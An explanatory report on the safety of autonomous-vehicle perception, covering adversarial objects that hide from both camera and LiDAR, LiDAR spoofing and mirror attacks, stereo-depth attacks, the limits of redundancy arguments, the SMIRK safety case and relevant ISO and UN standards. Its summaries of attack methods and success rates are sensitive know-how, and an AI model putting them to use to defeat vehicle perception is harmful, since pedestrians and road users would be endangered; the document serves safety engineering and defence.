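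Recorded driving data probably also leaves out some causes of shared failures. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, divide the faults of cameras, LiDAR and radar into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. They found that public datasets of difficult conditions mostly cover weather and contain few faults of other kinds. For instance, a timing mismatch between sensors could put a moving object in two places without either sensor appearing broken. They have released a toolkit that adds 94 types of fault to recorded data, so developers can now test some of these cases.

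Fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. A car might then keep driving on effectively a single channel, and nobody would know until that channel failed too.

### One object that hides from both sensors

A printed patch changes an object's colour but barely affects its shape, so it has little effect on LiDAR. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead optimised the shape of a 3D-printed object, because shape affects both the camera image and the laser points. The resulting object can look like a slightly worn traffic cone.

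One study altered the shapes of a cone, a bench and a child's toy car to prevent detection, then added computer-generated versions to 100 recorded street scenes. An attack counted as successful only if the camera network and the LiDAR network both missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. The success rate was between 91% and 100% for every object and pair of networks, compared with 8% for random dents of a similar size. Objects optimised against one pair of networks also succeeded against other pairs about 75% of the time.

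In simulation, a car running Baidu's Apollo software at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so a tracker had no detections to carry forward.

The physical evidence is more limited. With a LiDAR mounted on a real vehicle, the detector found an ordinary 75-centimetre box in 85% of frames and an altered one in only 1%. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested camera and LiDAR together only in a miniature scene, where the altered cone fooled both at 18 of 20 positions. The attack required full knowledge of the networks. The researchers also did not test detectors that fuse the two sensors inside one network.

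Simple defences did not help much. The best of them, which smooths the sensor data, lowered the attack's success rate to 66% without affecting the detection of normal cones. Cao, Wang and colleagues did not adapt their attack to this defence, and an attacker who did might well succeed more often.

A LiDAR algorithm without a neural network might have detected the cone. The altered cone still reflects laser light and is a metre tall, so the geometric algorithm in Perception Simplex would probably classify its points as an obstacle, though the 2021 tests did not include such an algorithm. If it would, using a different kind of algorithm on the LiDAR data would help a safety layer more than using another network.

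#### An attack without access to the network

Attackers no longer need the detectors' internal details. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) attacked YOLOv10x, a camera detector, and MambaFusion, which fuses camera and LiDAR data. A language model revised the description of a pedestrian-like 3D object, and a generator turned each description into an object. The detectors' boxes and confidence scores guided the next revision.

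| Object optimised against | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Camera detector only | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% |
| Fusion detector only | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |

The objects also transferred to detectors they were not optimised against. When another camera detector, DINO, replaced YOLOv10x, the detectors in both channels still missed 53.7% of the objects. On a different dataset, KITTI, the joint miss rate was 58.9%.

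The 2021 attack reached a joint rate of only 20.9% in this comparison, but the two studies used different detectors and threat models, and Li and colleagues caution against comparing the figures directly. All of Li and colleagues' objects were computer-generated and stood 5 to 15 metres from the car. Their attack also created a new object for each scene, using up to 800 detector queries. An attacker could hardly do that with a commercial car without a similar detector to practise on.

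The fusion detector also uses camera images, so the two detectors aren't separate channels. The results therefore don't show how often a LiDAR-only channel would miss such an object.

### Attacks on the LiDAR

LiDAR spoofing sends laser light into the sensor to create false measurements. The proof behind Perception Simplex assumes that the sensors work, so it offers no protection against spoofing.

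Spoofing has practical limits, however. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, reports that attackers can fake only a small number of points within a narrow range of angles, and that newer sensors have countermeasures. Faking an object within 5 metres, where it would cause immediate hard braking, remains difficult against modern equipment. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) describes two of those countermeasures, random timing of the laser pulses and "fingerprinting", which helps a sensor recognise its own light.

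Zhang and colleagues argue that a false vehicle farther away could also cause hard braking if it seemed to be moving into the car's path. The tracker would give it a velocity, and the prediction module would extend its course to a collision. The attacker would have to keep up the deception over many frames, which the researchers consider possible with existing methods. If the car also fuses camera data, the false measurement has to outweigh the camera's correct one.

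An attacker can fool a LiDAR with mirrors and no electronics. The sensor calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line, so a mirror can make a reflected object appear where it isn't. A mirror can also deflect the beams so that a real obstacle returns no signal. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) produced both effects outdoors with about $60 worth of mirrors. On a test vehicle running the Autoware driving software, mirrors caused false detections and emergency braking.

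Mirrors are a more serious problem for a geometric algorithm than adversarial shapes, because Perception Simplex's proof requires every beam to return a signal, and mirrors directly violate that condition. A mirror between the car and an obstacle also blocks the camera's view of the obstacle, so the camera would have to detect the mirror itself.

The attacker needs to place the mirrors in advance, and the effect depends on their size and angle and on the car's position. Yahia and colleagues discuss thermal cameras, light fingerprinting and sensor fusion as possible defences, but acknowledge that each has practical limits.

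### False distances from stereo cameras

Some cars, drones and robots measure distance with two cameras instead of a LiDAR. These stereo systems find the same point in both images and calculate its distance from how far it shifts between them. If they match the wrong points, they get the wrong distance.

*DoubleStar* (2021) describes an early attack of this kind, in which strong light sources make the system detect a nonexistent obstacle close ahead. Repeating patterns can also cause matching errors because many points look alike. But a simple pattern on a small patch isn't always enough. In one *DepthVanish* (2025) test, the system estimated that such a patch was 7.1 metres away when its true distance was 7 metres.

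A newer attack has a much larger effect. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to make a commercial stereo camera, the ZED2, place real obstacles up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking, and simulations suggest it works at up to 40 km/h. Existing defences failed to stop the attack, so they propose a new one that looks for suspicious matches.

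With an error of 20 metres, the car in the earlier braking example would not brake for an obstacle 9 metres away, because the obstacle would seem to be 29 metres away.

Two of the affected systems are conventional matching algorithms without a neural network, so replacing a network with a geometric method doesn't by itself make a channel robust. Adding LiDAR doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because Bhupathiraju and colleagues report a similar weakness in a model that fuses stereo and LiDAR data.

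### Why low correlation doesn't stop an attacker

The correlation between two detectors' failures can reveal little about an attack, as the results for *Agent-OBJ* show. Before optimisation, the detectors missed 5% and 20% of the objects, and both missed 1%, as independence predicts. After optimisation against both, they missed 68% and 96%, and the joint rate was 64.0%, slightly below the 65.3% that independence predicts. The correlation therefore went from zero to slightly negative, but joint misses became 64 times as common because the attack raised both detectors' miss rates.

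More generally, a joint miss rate is an average over situations:

$$P(\text{both miss})=\sum_s w_s\,P(\text{both miss}\mid s)$$

Here $w_s$ is how often situation *s* occurs in normal driving. An attacker can ignore these frequencies and create the situation with the highest joint miss rate. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000, and the only obstacle both miss is a particular object that a car meets once in 100 million encounters. The joint miss rate is then one in 100 million and ρ is exactly zero, so the system would pass any test of independence. An attacker who finds and copies that object can make both channels fail every time.

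Using both a camera and a LiDAR still makes a hiding attack harder. Objects optimised against the camera detector alone fooled it 78% of the time, but fooled both the camera and LiDAR detectors only 20% of the time. To do better, the attacker had to optimise against both, which requires access to both detectors or to similar ones. An attacker could also attack each sensor separately, for example with a sticker for the camera and a laser for the LiDAR, but Cao, Wang and colleagues note that this costs more, is easier to notice and requires precise coordination.

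A third type of sensor would probably make the attack even harder. Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions on the car. They don't expect this to rule out the attack, because an object's shape also affects radar signals, and radar detectors often use neural networks too.

An attacker who only wants the car to brake doesn't face these extra difficulties under the either-channel rule, and each added channel gives that attacker another target.

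## How a separate perception module changes the safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It starts from a top claim, such as "the car stops for a pedestrian in its lane", and breaks that claim into premises that a proof, a test or a measurement can support. A separate perception module changes those premises, and so changes which one an attacker can most easily make false.

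### Three ways to argue that the car will stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop. The top claim of the safety argument is that the car stops in time whenever it is within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, such as city streets in daylight. The table compares three designs: an end-to-end policy (one network that turns sensor data into driving decisions), a safety layer that reads a learned detector, and a safety layer with its own perception channel.

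| | End-to-end policy alone | Layer with a learned detector | Layer with its own channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The car stops for the pedestrian | The same | The same |
| Main premises | The policy brakes in time in every scene in the ODD | The detector reports the pedestrian in time and to within ε; the braking rule is correct | The channel finds every obstacle that is tall enough; its sensor works; the driving software can't interfere with it |
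| Possible evidence | Simulation, track tests, road driving | Detector tests, certified recall, a proof of the rule | A proof of detection, sensor tests, an analysis of shared parts |
| Premise most exposed to attack | The test scenes resemble those on the road | The detector doesn't miss the pedestrian | Laser light returns from the pedestrian undisturbed |

The evidence that an end-to-end policy is safe is almost entirely statistical. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public papers on such systems report better test results rather than formal guarantees. An attacker can undermine statistical evidence by creating a scene unlike any in the tests. The DERAIL attack did this to four planners that had no safety filter.

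A safety layer with a learned detector brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, whatever the policy proposes, so the safety argument doesn't have to assume anything about the policy. But the proof of the braking rule assumes that perception is correct, so the detector is the weak point. If a pattern on a pedestrian's coat makes the detector miss the pedestrian, the safety layer won't brake. If the policy uses the same detector, it will miss the pedestrian too, and neither the policy nor the safety layer will brake for them.

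An ordinary printed pattern no longer works against a car with a separate LiDAR channel like the one in Perception Simplex, so an attacker would need something like a mirror or a laser. A standing adult is easily tall enough to meet the channel's detectability condition. However, the channel's guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who is walking into the car's path, so the safety argument needs an extra premise for that case.

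Engineers can use a second channel in a safety case in two ways, each requiring different evidence. If the channel's own guarantee is enough to support the top claim, they only have to show that a fault in the driving software can't corrupt the channel. If neither channel is good enough alone, they have to combine the two miss rates, which requires evidence about how often both fail together. Weast (2020) takes the second approach in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, and multiplies the two failure rates as Mobileye does, assuming without measurement that the channels are independent.

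### A requirement that engineers can test

A separate perception module lets engineers set a requirement for its output. In the pedestrian example, the detector must report the person before the gap shrinks to 21 metres plus ε. A test team can check this without running the planner. An end-to-end policy might contain the same information, but it doesn't have to output it.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, show how such a requirement can follow from a target for the whole vehicle. Their example is a car on a straight road that brakes for stationary objects. The expected number of collisions is

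$$\mathbb{E}[N_c]=P(\text{hit})\times\mathbb{E}[N_o]$$

Here $N_o$ is the number of obstacles the car meets, and $P(\text{hit})$ is the probability that it hits a given obstacle. Suppose the target is at most one collision per 10 million kilometres and, according to traffic data, a car meets a pedestrian standing in its lane once per 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, the car can hit at most one in 10,000 of these pedestrians.

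Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a collision. Waiting for them on the road would take 30 million kilometres of driving, the same distance as testing the top claim directly. Collecting or staging the encounters reduces that distance, but the results are valid only if the encounters resemble those that happen naturally.

The company can also reuse the two factors separately. If it replaces the detector, the traffic data still apply. If the car moves to a city with more pedestrians, the old detector tests may still apply, provided the new streets and people look similar enough. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that direct road testing would in principle have to start again after most changes to the system.

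Their method makes pessimistic assumptions wherever the data don't justify better ones, which matters a lot for a detector. A detector might have ten chances to find a pedestrian in time and miss 7% of the time at each. If the misses are independent, it fails all ten times in fewer than one encounter in 100 billion. Without that assumption, we can conclude only that it fails in at most 7% of encounters. To meet the target of one in 10,000 without assuming independence, the detector would need a miss rate that low on at least one of the ten chances.

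The module also reduces the amount of software that needs a proof. The braking rule is one inequality, whereas even a small YOLO model has more than seven million parameters. But proving the rule still leaves a learned detector in the safety argument, so the hardest part of the verification remains, and only a simpler channel removes it.

### New ways to fail

A safety layer can brake when nobody is in the lane, and a driver following too closely may then hit the vehicle from behind. Its safety case therefore needs a second top-level claim about unnecessary braking. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an early paper on the braking system SMIRK, lists rear-end collisions as a hazard of incorrect emergency braking. Weast argues that false alarms are uncomfortable but don't cause crashes as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also treat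 them as harmless in their example, but it has no other traffic.

The layer can also interfere with a good decision. If the policy has begun to steer around the pedestrian, full braking may make the manoeuvre harder to complete. Braking is not always the safer action, so a designer has to show that the layer's replacement action is at least as safe as the one it blocks.

The interface itself needs justification, because a detector can meet its specification and still give the layer the wrong information. Engineers have to settle whether the reported distance refers to the pedestrian's near side or centre, how old the measurement may be, and what an empty list means. It could mean that the road is clear, that the detector has missed someone, or that the camera has stopped sending images.

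If the argument combines the channels' miss rates, engineers also have to examine everything the channels share. Channels with separate sensors may still share a power supply, a clock, a computer or a supplier of training labels. The earlier camera and LiDAR results also showed that channels can miss the same pedestrian even without a shared component.

### The case for end-to-end driving

Passing a list of objects from the detector to the planner discards information. Suppose a pedestrian is half hidden behind a van and the detector assigns the pedestrian's bounding box a confidence of 0.28. If the detection threshold is 0.3, the planner receives a list that omits the pedestrian. An end-to-end policy could respond to the same weak evidence by slowing down.

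Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI development at Tesla, makes this argument in a transcript published by CEO Interviews. He calls the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and says it can lose critical information because uncertainty is hard to pass through the whole system. The Tempe crash partly supports him, because Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time her label changed.

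Elluswamy also concedes that a modular approach was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He said that Tesla used to prefer that approach for this reason, but found it difficult to write human values into code. The article also reports that Wayve, a British developer, believes a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

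These are good reasons to expect an end-to-end policy to drive better, and it may well hit fewer pedestrians as a result, but they don't make it easier to prove how rarely it will hit one. Researchers are also working on such proof. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops safety argument templates for driving models that combine vision, language and action. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a method, developed with Wayve, for testing driving datasets regardless of how the system is designed.

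A developer can combine end-to-end training with a safety layer. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its model end to end but also has it output explicit objects, which the car uses for safety checks while driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects both a single opaque network and a large collection of small modules, which it calls unmaintainable at scale. It describes a separate, AI-based layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

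The layer Waymo calls independent may not have its own perception channel. The 2025 post describes one model that produces both the car's planned paths and signals for validating them. If the layer also relies on that model to detect pedestrians, a pattern that hides a pedestrian from the model also hides them from the layer. The layer could still catch a bad plan when the model has detected the pedestrian, and such planning errors are probably more common than pedestrians hidden by a pattern.

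Waymo also has a commercial interest in this debate. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president warns that competitors introduce risks by relying on single end-to-end systems.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, so the most useful example comes from a research prototype called SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and the full safety case for its pedestrian recognition component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

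#### How SMIRK decides to brake

1. A radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, it requests a camera check.
2. A small YOLOv5 model looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt version suggests an unfamiliar object.
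4. A set of simple rules rejects physically implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If everything agrees, SMIRK brakes as hard as possible.

SMIRK has no channel that can brake without its learned detector. The radar can start the braking process, but every later step can only prevent braking.

#### The argument and its requirements

The safety argument's top claim is that the recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. Borg and colleagues built the argument with AMLAS, a method from the University of York that produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The argument includes an explicit assumption that the requirements themselves are right, which a separate hazard analysis supports.

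The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, which can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. The team therefore added the anomaly detector to stop SMIRK from braking for objects such as cones and cubes.

They turned these hazards into measurable limits and tested them on 208,884 simulated images. A partner company that had not developed the model led the tests. The people in the images were a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. The table gives the main results. The first three rows are shares of all images within the stated distance, including a few without a pedestrian.

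| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while their results table uses a 3% limit. By the written limits, the detector alone fails on false positives and the complete component fails on repeated misses.

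The position results are stronger. SMIRK had to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. A braking rule needs this kind of evidence for ε, although these results come from a simulator and exclude pedestrians whom SMIRK missed.

#### The anomaly detector and the construction worker

The anomaly detector rejected all the simple shapes, as the team intended. But it also rejected pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927. Borg and colleagues' breakdown by type of pedestrian shows that, over all distances, the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The training images contained a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business-casual clothes, so the worker's clothing presumably made him look unfamiliar.

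SMIRK's check for objects that look unlike its training data has a serious design weakness. SMIRK does not brake for objects that fail the check, and these can include an oddly dressed person as well as a cone. An object that fails once stays rejected, so a single bad frame can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. The check is off for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable there.

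The safety case justifies not braking for an unfamiliar object in the lane because an attentive driver remains in control. A driverless car would need to brake for the object.

#### Tests of the whole system

Borg and colleagues also ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the construction worker in four encounters, and for none of the shapes. Two encounters still ended in a collision, one at almost full speed. In both, the pedestrian started at most 20 metres away. Both counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK begin to brake, not that the car stop.

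The detector tests have the opposite mismatch. They count a box as a false positive if it overlaps a real pedestrian by too little, even though braking for that person would be correct. Both cases show why an interface requirement needs its own justification, since a component can pass when the car hits someone or fail when the car responds correctly.

#### Limits and attacks

The ODD is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The simulator contains only objects that someone added, so the detector has seen very few things that aren't pedestrians. The radar data are also simplified, with one signature for all people and another for all shapes. Even with these limits, the safety case is long, and a version for ordinary city driving would have to be far larger.

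Borg and colleagues' safety case for SMIRK follows ISO 21448 in excluding deliberate attacks, and they gave security a low priority. They recommend considering safety and security together and planned to study attacks on SMIRK later.

SMIRK would probably be easy to attack. A pattern on a coat could prevent braking by hiding the pedestrian from YOLOv5, which many published patches already target. Even if YOLOv5 still detected the pedestrian, the anomaly detector might reject the pattern as unfamiliar, which would also prevent braking. None of the 34 items in the safety case would reveal either problem.

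### What the standards cover

Different standards apply depending on why the car fails to detect a pedestrian. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. The draft described in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* explicitly excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. It therefore covers a failed camera, but not a detector that can't cope with low sun when the camera is working.

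ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance. It excludes cybersecurity threats and faults covered by ISO 26262.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI components. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and describes properties that developers can use to build a safety argument. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard.

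ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, including how to identify threats and rate the risk. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address but does not prescribe a particular design or a minimum test result.

| Why the car misses the pedestrian | Most relevant document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The camera has failed | ISO 26262 | 2018 edition; a draft of part 8 of the next edition has been out for a 12-week vote since 14 October |
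| Low sun overwhelms a working detector | ISO 21448 | 2022 edition; a revision project began in October 2025 |
| The training data contain too few people at night | ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO 21448 | Published in December 2024; marked for revision |
| Someone has altered the detector's software | ISO/SAE 21434 | First edition published in 2021 |
| Any of these, as part of the overall argument | UL 4600 | First published in 2020 and updated since |

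Dividing the work between safety and security teams can leave out an attack such as a pattern on a coat. The safety team can set it aside because it is deliberate, as the SMIRK team did, and the security team may overlook it because nobody has broken into the vehicle's computers. A manufacturer can avoid this by making one team responsible for physical attacks on perception and including the results in the main safety case.

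#### UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are built around a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks.

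According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed text would require manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, document a comprehensive safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles after release. The safety case would have to cover the entire driving task, so evidence about a detector alone would not be enough.

Each participating country implements the Global Technical Regulation through its own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley explained before the vote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so adoption doesn't make the rules binding everywhere at once. There is also a parallel UN Regulation, numbered 185 in amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

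### Why an attack rate is not a failure rate

Safety engineers routinely add up failure rates. The strictest ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours. A fleet of 50,000 robotaxis, each driving 4,000 hours a year, drives 200 million hours a year, so a part that just met this target would fail about twice a year across the fleet. Parts wear out for physical reasons that laboratory tests can reproduce, and they usually fail in different cars and places.

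It is tempting to treat attacks in the same way:

$$\text{harmful attacks per hour}=\text{attacks per hour}\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attack})$$

The equation is correct, but engineers can't measure its terms as they would for hardware, because the number of attacks depends on what people decide to do. If the fleet completes its 200 million hours without an attack, the usual statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 1.5 attacks per 100 million hours. That limit holds only if the next year resembles the last.

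Suppose someone publishes a pattern that hides a pedestrian from this model of car in 60% of encounters, and someone else puts it on a life-sized figure at a junction that 1,000 of the cars pass each day. The cars would fail to detect the figure about 600 times a day, even though no component had worn out and no software had changed. Every car had the same fault from the beginning, so an attacker only had to find it once.

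An attack's probability of success depends on the attack as well as the car, so a measured figure can become outdated when someone designs a better attack, as happened with SysAdv's attack on stop signs.

Redundancy also works differently against an attacker, who can work on both channels until both fail. The second channel makes an attack harder, but engineers cannot treat that added difficulty as a probability and multiply it.

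ISO/SAE 21434 handles this by rating how feasible an attack is. One method it allows considers the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, access and equipment an attacker needs. Designing a coat pattern may take an expert with a copy of the detector, but anyone with a printer can use a published one. The rating therefore has to be reviewed whenever a relevant attack appears, and the safety case needs a plan for detecting attacks and updating or withdrawing the cars.

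A manufacturer can still make a testable claim about attacks by stating the largest pattern allowed on the pedestrian's coat and how often the car must still stop. An independent team would then have the complete model and a fixed number of months to find an allowed pattern that makes the car stop less often than claimed, which would prove the claim false. A failed search would be evidence about attackers with similar resources, but not about those with more time or a better method. A claim of "fewer than one successful attack per 100 million hours" can't be tested, because nobody can sample future attackers.
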